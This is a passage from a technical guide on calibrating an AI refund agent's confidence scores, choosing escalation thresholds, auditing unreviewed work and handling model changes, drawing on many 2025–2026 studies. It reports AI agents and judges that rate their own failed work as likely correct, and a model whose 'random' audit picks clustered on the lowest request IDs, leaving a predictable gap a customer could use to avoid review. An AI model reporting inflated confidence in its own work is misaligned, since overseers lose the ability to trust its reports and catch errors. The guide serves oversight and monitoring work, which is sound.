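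The judge can be the same model that did the work, given a new prompt. Bouchard and Chauhan gave each model its own transcript, the company policy and the tool descriptions, and found this to be the best of the cheap options in most of their settings. However, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured a serious weakness of this method on harder work in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*.

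The study used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read and search the code but not run or change it. It gave estimates before the work started, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after the work finished. In another variant, the agent was prompted to look for bugs in the finished work before giving an estimate.

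| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate is far too high, and overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3. An operator who accepted work scored 0.7 or higher would have accepted most of the failures.

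The estimates made before the work started ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards for all three models, even though the later agent could see the solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor can't get worse as it sees more of a run, so if the effect is real, it comes from how the models use the extra information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution anchors the estimate. On one browser task, the early agent gave 45% because it couldn't be sure of the exact name of a setting. The later agent saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

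None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Gemini had only 22 successes. *Last Step Matters* argues that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks, which appears to contradict the finding, but its agents rated the usefulness of each tool call as they worked, rather than how hard the task looked at the outset.

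Estimates made during the work were no better. Average confidence fell as the work went on, but by about as much on solved tasks as on failed ones. Claude's average fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and the drop was a little larger on the tasks it solved. A rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs as well as failing ones.

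Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates and improved calibration for every model. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave out the new field.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the prompt lowered estimates almost equally on solved tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Rescaling the ordinary estimates against past outcomes would have calibrated them better without the extra work. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, which suggests the search found real problems, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

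The bug-hunting check cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one. Checking a refund should cost less, because a refund is simpler than a software patch. Even $0.52 is about a sixth of the $3 cost of the shop's human review.

Using a different company's model as the judge didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. GPT's higher scores for its own patches may be partly justified, since Gemini also rated them higher and GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks. A vote among the three models wouldn't have helped either. Before the work started, they agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

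These results cover programming tasks and three models from around the end of 2025. The judges were not trained for the job and could not run tests. Judging refunds should be easier, because the judge can often check facts directly, for example by comparing the order number in the complaint with the one in the proposal.

### Features of the whole run

Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), doesn't ask a model for an opinion. It records the token probabilities at every step and turns them into 48 numbers that describe the run. There are 19 for how confidence changes between steps, 14 for the state of the first and last steps, ten for how steady the probabilities are, and five for the number of steps and their length in tokens. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then combines them:

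score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the list of 48 numbers and *w* and *b* are weights fitted to past runs with known outcomes. One version keeps all 48, and another drops those that add little.

The method needs far fewer examples than a large neural network. In a comparison using 100 to 400 labelled runs, it had lower and steadier error than five alternatives, including two networks that read the raw probabilities. The shop could use the 1,000 refunds it checked at random as labelled examples. Computing the features takes less than 10 milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens.

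Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks. The results below are for the version with fewer features. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual success rate, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence: calibration error / AUROC | HTC: calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
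| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

HTC improves calibration much more than ranking. The comparison slightly favours HTC, because it was trained on labelled outcomes and the stated percentages were not adjusted using them. On SimpleQA, rescaling the last step's token confidence reduced its calibration error to 0.071, almost as low as HTC's, but HTC still ranked the answers better. On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the calibration improvement probably comes from learning that the agent seldom succeeds, since the AUROC rose by only 0.03. The labels also contain errors, because a language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases checked.

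HTC fitted on one kind of task also doesn't always work on another. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it on SimpleQA and applied it to another set of factual questions, its calibration error was 0.070, slightly better than when they fitted it on those questions directly. When they applied the SimpleQA version to GPQA, the error was 0.304. A version fitted on seven benchmarks had an error of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants. That was better than the 0.142 for a version fitted on GAIA itself, though the seven-benchmark version ranked the runs less well. HTC fitted to a shop's refunds may therefore not work for its parcel redirections.

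HTC scores complete runs, so it can't yet be used to detect problems partway through. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting versions to partial runs but haven't tested this. The shop could cut off each run's record at the refund proposal and fit the weights to predict whether the proposal was right. That would give a score in time to compare it with the threshold.

An operator who has the model's weights can also use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating each token. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from them. In live use, the software can collect the activations as the agent works, without running the model again.

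### Training the agent to predict the outcome

Hathidara tried to make the stated percentage itself more informative. At every step, the agent chose an action and gave a confidence *c* from 0 to 1 that the attempt would eventually succeed. Once the outcome *Y* was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), every step in the attempt earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

based on the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. An honest forecast earns the most on average. If the true chance of success is 20%, an agent that reports 0.2 expects a reward of 0.84, while one that reports 0.9 expects 0.35.

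Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on household tasks (ALFWorld), from 0.578 to 0.722 on text adventures (TextWorld) and from 0.462 to 0.850 on online shopping (WebShop). The 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. The exact form of the reward made little difference, as six versions gave overlapping results on the shopping tasks.

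Much of this improvement arises because failed attempts tend to last longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. A formula using only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 on the three environments, beating the trained confidence on the first two. After Hathidara controlled for both factors, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with roughly 0.5 before training. The agent therefore learned something beyond how long it had been running, most clearly on the shopping tasks, although that test set contained only about 20 successful steps.

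Before training, token entropy predicted success better than the stated percentage in all three environments. After training, the stated percentage was the better predictor, because token entropy had fallen in general, including on steps that led to failure. An operator who trains an agent this way may therefore no longer be able to use token probabilities to check the stated percentage.

Hathidara then trained the agent while it worked on live household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent still solved about 20% of its tasks. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that reported 0.057 at every step would have almost no calibration error, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose what to escalate.

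The first three steps provide better evidence because the length of an attempt can't yet help predict its outcome. In these steps, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and the success rate among the most confident 10% of steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The improvement came from recognizing which tasks were hard. Hathidara found that the trained agents were no better than the untrained one at telling good attempts from bad ones at the *same* household task. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both kinds of attempt, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. The text adventures showed a gain in the early steps, but it disappeared over the full attempt, and Hathidara couldn't tell whether the confidence reward had caused it.

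Such a score would mostly flag difficult complaints. This is already useful to the shop, which uses the threshold to select which customers' refunds to escalate. But the score could easily miss an agent that opens the wrong order when handling a simple complaint.

The method also requires a model that the operator can train. One live training run took about eight hours on a single high-end GPU, so the computing needs are modest, but the results come from small models in text-based simulations. A test with a 14-billion-parameter model gave results in the same direction, but they were inconclusive. The 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded at live shopping less than 2% of the time, too rarely for that test to show whether the method works there.

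### Choosing a source

The published figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which source of confidence scores is best for refunds. The shop can compare several sources on the same random sample of checked refunds, starting with the cheap ones. It should include a baseline built from plain facts, such as the number of steps, the type of complaint and whether the order lookup found one match. An expensive score is worth paying for only if it ranks refunds better than that baseline. After the baseline, a judge that looks for errors is probably the best source to try first, because it needs no special access and doesn't repeat any actions.

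| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities from the provider | Almost none | Measures wording; results depend on how steps are combined |
| Stated percentage | None | A few tokens, or one extra call | Usually high whether the agent is right or wrong |
| Agreement among repeated runs | A safe copy of the tools and a simulated customer | One full run per repeat | Misses errors that the agent makes every time |
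| Judge | The record of the run | One call, or a longer investigation | Overconfident about plausible work |
| Features of the whole run (HTC) | Token probabilities and a few hundred labelled runs | Milliseconds per run, plus labelling | May fail on new kinds of task; untested on partial runs |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | Little in live use | Unavailable for models that the operator can't run itself |
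| Confidence trained on outcomes | A model the operator can train, and tasks with known outcomes | Hours of GPU time, then a few tokens per step | Recognizes hard tasks better than bad attempts |

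## Testing and correcting the confidence score

Whichever source the shop chooses, the cost rule for the threshold works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the shop sends out 700 refunds a day without review, with an average score of 0.97, and hasn't yet checked whether any were correct. If the scores are calibrated, about 21 of those refunds are wrong and cost $1,260. Reviewing all 700 would cost $2,100, so the shop saves $840 by not reviewing them. If only 90% are right, 70 are wrong and cost $4,200, twice the price of reviewing them all. The shop would see the same daily figures in both cases, 70% coverage and 300 reviews.

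In Theorem 2, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias of μ shifts the effective threshold from the intended τ to τ − μ, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

A bias of 0.07 lowers the shop's effective threshold from 0.95 to 0.88. A refund with a 0.89 true chance of being correct then goes out at an expected loss of $6.60, although a review would cost only $3. A bias of −0.03 raises the effective threshold to 0.98, so the shop pays $3 to review a refund with a true chance of 0.97, whose expected loss without review is only $1.80. Overconfidence is more dangerous because it can let through a $60 loss, while underconfidence wastes at most the $3 review.

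The shop can't correct a bias of 0.07 by raising the threshold by the same amount, because the new threshold would be 1.02 and no refund can score above 1. That limit also means a real bias can't stay constant all the way up the scale, so the shop has to find out how far off the scores are at each level.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

The test needs a set of proposals with their original scores and a verdict on each. The shop should pick them at random from the whole range of scores, including refunds that would normally go out. The person checking them shouldn't see the scores. Ten refunds are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test needs hundreds.

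| Score | Refunds | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of proposals that were right against their confidence score. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the agent is overconfident at every level.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which averages the gaps and weights each one by its share of the refunds. Here it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.20.

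The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right refund as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It can be calculated without grouping the refunds. Each right refund scored 0.98 adds 0.0004 to the total, while the wrong one scored 0.98 adds 0.9604. The ten refunds add up to 2.372, so the Brier score is 0.237. Lower is better, and the shop would have got 0.21 by scoring every refund 0.70, the share of refunds that were right. Poor calibration and poor ranking both raise the Brier score, so it is good for comparing two sources but doesn't show which problem a source has.

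To calculate AUROC, the shop pairs each of the seven right refunds with each of the three wrong ones. A pair counts as 1 point if the right refund has the higher score and as half a point if the scores are tied. The wrong refund at 0.98 contributes 2 points, all from ties, the one at 0.90 contributes 5, and the one at 0.70 contributes 6.5. The total is 13.5 points from 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.64.

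ECE counts errors at every confidence level alike, including those that don't affect escalation. A refund scored 0.60 goes to a reviewer whether its actual chance of being right is 50% or 70%. Researchers also often use ten bands of equal width, which puts every score from 0.90 to 1 into one band, with the shop's threshold in the middle. The shop should use narrower bands around the threshold, such as 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 0.97.

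*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) shows that models with similar overall calibration error can differ widely on their most confident answers. When filling gaps in proofs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had an overall error between 0.12 and 0.13. Among answers with the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. An operator who automated only these answers would have found the confidence scores much more accurate for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini.

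The shop should repeat the check for each type of action, because an average can hide opposite biases, as it did for GPT-5-mini on loans and toxic comments. Using narrow bands and separating action types leaves fewer cases in each group. If a band has 100 refunds and the true accuracy is 95%, the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 91% to 99%.

### How well calibrated current models are

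Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, and their paper is the usual reference for temperature scaling, one of the corrections described below. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that language models can express calibrated confidence with the right prompt. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

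ffrench-Constant and colleagues then tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Always guessing and stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367.

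Two studies of newer models compare stated confidence with results on longer tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), agents answered each of 41 questions three times from a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The folder held only the relevant files in one condition and also held many irrelevant ones in the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. The rows for document questions include only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

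| Model | Work | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Documents, full folder | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, relevant files only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Documents, full folder | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, so a threshold could do little to separate them. Fable 5's confidence scores varied more. They were close to calibrated at the highest levels, but only 65% of its answers with 80 to 89% confidence were right. The test is small, and an audit found that its automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be narrower.

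The model's forecasts for the conjectures were extremely badly calibrated but still somewhat useful for ranking. The model settled about 5% of the conjectures to which it had given a 50 to 69% chance of success, 18% of those at 70 to 79%, and three of the eight at 80 to 89%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes the true value could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but a shop that compared such forecasts with a cost-based threshold would be badly misled.

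Task difficulty explains much of the difference between the studies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) offers a simple mechanism, at least for small models. Across 11 models of very different sizes, the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 on both question sets. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

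If the shop's agent behaves the same way, it may look well calibrated on cracked kettles but be far too confident about disputed warranty claims. A calibration figure published for the same model on other work is weak evidence about either.

### Rescaling the scores

If the shop has enough labelled refunds, it can fit a formula that turns each raw score into a more accurate one. *Temperature scaling* does this with a single number, *T*. It converts the raw score *c* to the logarithm of the odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), divides that by *T*, and converts the result back into a probability. A *T* above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. If refunds scored 0.97 are right 90% of the time, *T* is about 1.58. A raw score of 0.95 then becomes 0.87, and only refunds with a raw score above 0.99 meet the shop's threshold.

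Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Shen proves that if all the scores are above 0.5 and the accuracy is below 0.5, no temperature can remove all the miscalibration. The same limit applies to the conjecture forecasts, since none was below 0.5 and the success rate was 0.103. Even the best temperature would leave a calibration error of at least 0.397.

*Platt scaling* adds a second number:

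new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *b*)).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* set to 0. A nonzero *b* shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it can turn a score of 0.8 into 0.3. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, answered about a quarter of one set of school science questions correctly. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

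*Isotonic regression* fits the best step function that never goes down as the raw score goes up, without assuming a formula. If refunds scored 0.90 turned out to be right more often than those scored 0.98, it would merge the two groups and give them the same new score. In the ten-refund example, the share of refunds that were right already rises with the score, so the method replaces 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. The calibration error falls to zero, but only because the method is tested on the same ten refunds it was fitted to. In practice, the shop should fit on one half of its labelled refunds and test on the other.

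Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually have about the same calibration error. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between them, while temperature scaling could be worse by up to 0.19. Shen prefers Platt scaling for choosing thresholds because isotonic regression merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer possible thresholds.

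None of these methods corrects poor ranking. After rescaling, the ten refunds have a better Brier score (0.197), but their AUROC is still 0.64. Shen proves that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that always gives a higher raw score a higher new score. The top 700 refunds also stay the same, with the same errors among them, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, but it can't move a wrong refund below a right one that the agent ranked lower. When Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an agent's last-step confidence on graduate-level science questions, the calibration error dropped from 0.424 to 0.139, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.61.

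Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the school science questions correctly, and after Platt scaling its calibration error was only 0.051. But its AUROC was 0.509, so using its confidence to choose which answers to review would have been barely better than choosing at random.

The corrected scores for the ten refunds are all below 0.95, so every refund now goes to a reviewer. That is the right decision at these costs, because even in the best group one refund in five is wrong. The shop can let some refunds skip review again only if it gets better information about each one, such as scores from a different source. Fitting a separate curve for each type of action may also help. If the agent is overconfident about refunds and underconfident about redirections, separate curves can change how refunds rank against redirections, which a single curve can't do.

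### The refunds nobody checks

Selective feedback interferes with all these measures, because they need verdicts on proposals above the threshold as well as below it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same problem in predicting reoffending from pre-trial release data, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

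The shop's reviewers find 53 wrong refunds among the 300 they check each day. They would find the same 53 whether 7 or 70 of the 700 unreviewed refunds were wrong. The shop could fit a Platt curve to the reviewed refunds and extend it to scores above 0.95, but it could not know whether the extension was right.

An audit sample solves this if the shop knows the chance each refund had of being picked. With the 20 audits a day suggested earlier, each of the 700 unreviewed refunds has a 1 in 35 chance. After 50 working days, the shop has reviewed 15,000 low-scoring refunds and found 2,650 wrong, and it has audited 1,000 high-scoring ones and found 10 wrong. Each audited refund represents 35, so the 10 errors represent an estimated 350. Adding the 2,650 gives an estimated 3,000 errors in 50,000 refunds, or 6%. Without this weighting, the shop would count 2,660 errors in 16,000 checks, or nearly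 17%, which is far too high because most of the checks were of low-scoring refunds.

The shop should use the same weights in every other calculation, including when it computes ECE, the Brier score or AUROC, or fits a Platt curve. Each audited refund counts 35 times and each ordinary reviewed one counts once. The weights also magnify sampling error, so with 10 errors found in the audit, the true number among the 35,000 unreviewed refunds could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 640.

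The chances don't have to be equal, as long as none is zero. The shop might audit one in ten refunds scored just above the threshold and one in fifty of the rest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI-labelled records in statistical research, warns against the common practice of checking only the records the model has flagged. It also recommends assuming an error rate of 3/*n*, instead of zero, for any group whose first sample of *n* records contains no errors. With a rate of zero, the formula for dividing up the next round of checks would assign no more to that group, even though its error rate is still unknown.

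Software should draw the sample without the agent's involvement. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. Three picked almost none. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, came close to the right rate, but in one batch of 1,008 requests, all 17 it picked were among the 18 with ID numbers in the lowest 1% of the range. A customer who worked this out and could influence the ID could avoid review. When the researchers supplied a random number, all four models followed it almost perfectly.

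### Moving the threshold as audits come in

Audits can also adjust the threshold directly. In the method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people review every proposal below the threshold and spot-check the others with a fixed probability γ. The goal is to keep the share of the agent's errors that escape review close to a target α. Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the threshold changes by

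η (1 − π − α) / π,

where π is the chance that this proposal had of being reviewed and η sets the size of the steps. Correct proposals leave the threshold where it is.

With a 5% spot-check rate, a 10% target and η = 0.01, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, while one found in ordinary review lowers it by 0.001. The spot-check adjustment is much larger because one error found when checking 5% of cases suggests about 20 errors above the threshold.

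Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. The bound holds even if the model changes or customers adapt. It doesn't require calibrated scores, though better scores mean fewer reviews. The agent makes 60 errors a day, or 3,000 in 50 days, so the bound after 50 days is 120 / 3,000, or 4 percentage points.

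A bound this tight requires a very jumpy threshold. One error found in a spot check would push the threshold from 0.95 to 1.12, and for about two days, until it came back down, every refund would go to review. With η = 0.001 the steps are a tenth of the size, but the bound after 50 days is 34 points, which is too wide to be useful. The shop could reasonably use smaller steps and rely on its audit estimates as well as the proof. The method also assumes that reviewers notice every error they are shown.

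### How many refunds to audit

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly audited refunds is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 refunds is just under 5%. So if the shop audits 59 refunds and finds no errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs 299 audited refunds with no errors. The rule of 3/*n* approximates this calculation and gives 60 and 300 refunds.

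At 20 audits a day, auditing 59 refunds takes three working days and costs $177, and auditing 299 takes 15 days and costs $897. If the true error rate is 1%, the shop has only a 55% chance of finding no errors among 59 refunds and a 5% chance among 299. It can realistically expect to show that the rate is below 1% only if the true rate is well below that.

If the audits find one wrong refund, the shop can still support a low error rate, but it needs a larger sample. It needs 93 audits to support a rate below 5% and 473 to support one below 1%. Both figures come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact calculation for a count of errors, which Shen uses to certify thresholds. The shop should choose the sample size before it starts. If it keeps auditing and stops as soon as the results look good, the real confidence is lower than 95%.

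Each claim covers only the group that the shop sampled. The shop can't use error-free refunds to estimate the error rate of parcel redirections. Under the basic cost rule, redirections can go out unreviewed only if their error rate is around 0.5% or lower. To support that rate, the shop would have to check 598 redirections and find no mistakes. If the agent proposes 20 a day, that means checking every one for 30 working days.

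### When the model, prompt or tools change

Like the error guarantees described earlier, a calibration test can stop being valid after a new model version, a reworded prompt, or a change in a tool's output, such as an order-lookup tool returning three possible matches instead of one.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. If reliability has dropped noticeably, the operator should pause or go back to the old version. The paper also recommends periodic checks even when nothing seems to have changed, because operators who use a model through a provider usually can't control its numerical precision.

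*RADE* (2026) adds a second set of fresh cases and a simple statistic, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome. If the shop replays 300 old complaints on a copy of its systems, and the proposals for 24 of them switch between going out and being escalated, the statistic is 8%. The new version may be better, but the shop should read those 24 cases, starting with any that used to go to a person and now don't. The statistic misses a refund that still goes out but has changed from $30 to $60, so the shop also has to compare the proposals and get a new verdict on any that differ.

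A judge that scores the agent's work can also drift, even if the agent stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of model judges on the same items. Rescaling the scores with an isotonic curve fitted to a fixed set of items reduced disagreement near the decision boundary, but only to 19%, so an operator who changes judges shouldn't expect rescaling to restore the old behaviour.

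The error rate can rise because customers' requests change, even if the agent doesn't. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set one threshold for all questions and then altered the mix of question groups. The error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Suppose that in the shop, 1% of the unreviewed refunds for damaged goods are wrong, and 7% of those for lost parcels. If lost parcels make up a tenth of these refunds, the overall error rate is 1.6%. If they make up half in December, the rate is 4%, although the agent is as good at each kind of claim as before. A continuing audit of new refunds can reveal this increase, unlike replaying old complaints.

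The shop should also audit more heavily just after a change. If it checks 60 unreviewed refunds on the first day instead of 20 and finds no errors, it can rule out an error rate above 5% by that evening, at a cost of $180. Returning to 20 a day, it would need another 12 working days without an error to lower that limit to 1%.

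## Letting the agent decide when to ask

In the designs described so far, software outside the agent decides what to escalate. The operator can instead give the agent a tool for contacting a person and let the agent choose when to use it.

An external gate is easy to inspect. The shop can look up why a refund went to review (it scored 0.93 and the threshold was 0.95) and replay last month's refunds to see what a threshold of 0.97 would have done. It can also tune the gate to escalate a chosen share of cases. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, with a stronger model taking over instead of a person. One gate checks the task before work starts, and another checks each action along the way. If the early gate escalates a share *q* of tasks and the operator wants to escalate a share *p* in total, the later gate has to escalate (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) of the rest. For example,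 if the shop wants to escalate 30% of complaints and the early gate escalates 10%, the later gate has to escalate about 22% of the remainder.

But a confidence gate can fail when the model is overconfident. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior model that passes tasks to a senior one. As more of the confidence signals showed high confidence in wrong answers, accuracy fell and the junior model escalated less often.

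A single confidence score also doesn't show what the problem is. Suppose a customer who bought two kettles, for $40 and $60, asks for a refund on a cracked one without saying which. A score of 0.60 sends the refund to a reviewer, who has to discover the ambiguity. An agent that notices it can ask the customer. Or suppose one page of the shop's website allows returns for 30 days and another for 60. An agent that has read both pages can report the contradiction, which may affect hundreds of other refunds.

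### How models choose when nobody sets a threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models weigh the risk of an error sensibly when deciding for themselves whether to ask. They used eight models from four families and four main sets of recorded human decisions: hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic Wikipedia comments and film preferences. They used a fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a secondary check.

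Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how accurate a simple rule was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then predicted the outcome. In the second, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

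The last column below inverts the cost rule to show the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

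A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above a 50% escalation rate even when the hint states 100% accuracy. The thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because the models had no information about the costs, but none suits the refund shop, where an error costs 20 times as much as a review. An agent that behaved like GPT-5-mini would tend to issue a refund even with only a 60% chance of being right. Model size and family don't predict the threshold, so an operator who switches to a larger version of the same model may get very different behaviour.

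Without the hint, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Overconfidence was largely unrelated to reluctance to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97%, when the models' actual averages ranged from 75% to 80%, yet it had one of the highest escalation thresholds.

The researchers then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for acting. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

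| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much without the other. Even with both changes, it chose wrong about one time in five when comparing two numbers given in the prompt.

Fine-tuning removed these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With the standard wording, the trained model chose correctly every time, including on film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training.

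Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on hotels and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This did no harm when an error cost 2 or 50 times as much as an escalation, because the thresholds are then 50% and 98%, and any accuracy from 75% to 85% leads to the same decision. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, only 48% to 68% of choices were correct.

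The trained model therefore does the same job as the gate and needs the same input, a trustworthy probability for each refund. If the shop has that probability, one line of code can compare it with the threshold. Letting the agent make the comparison adds a source of error without adding information.

### Judging an action and taking one

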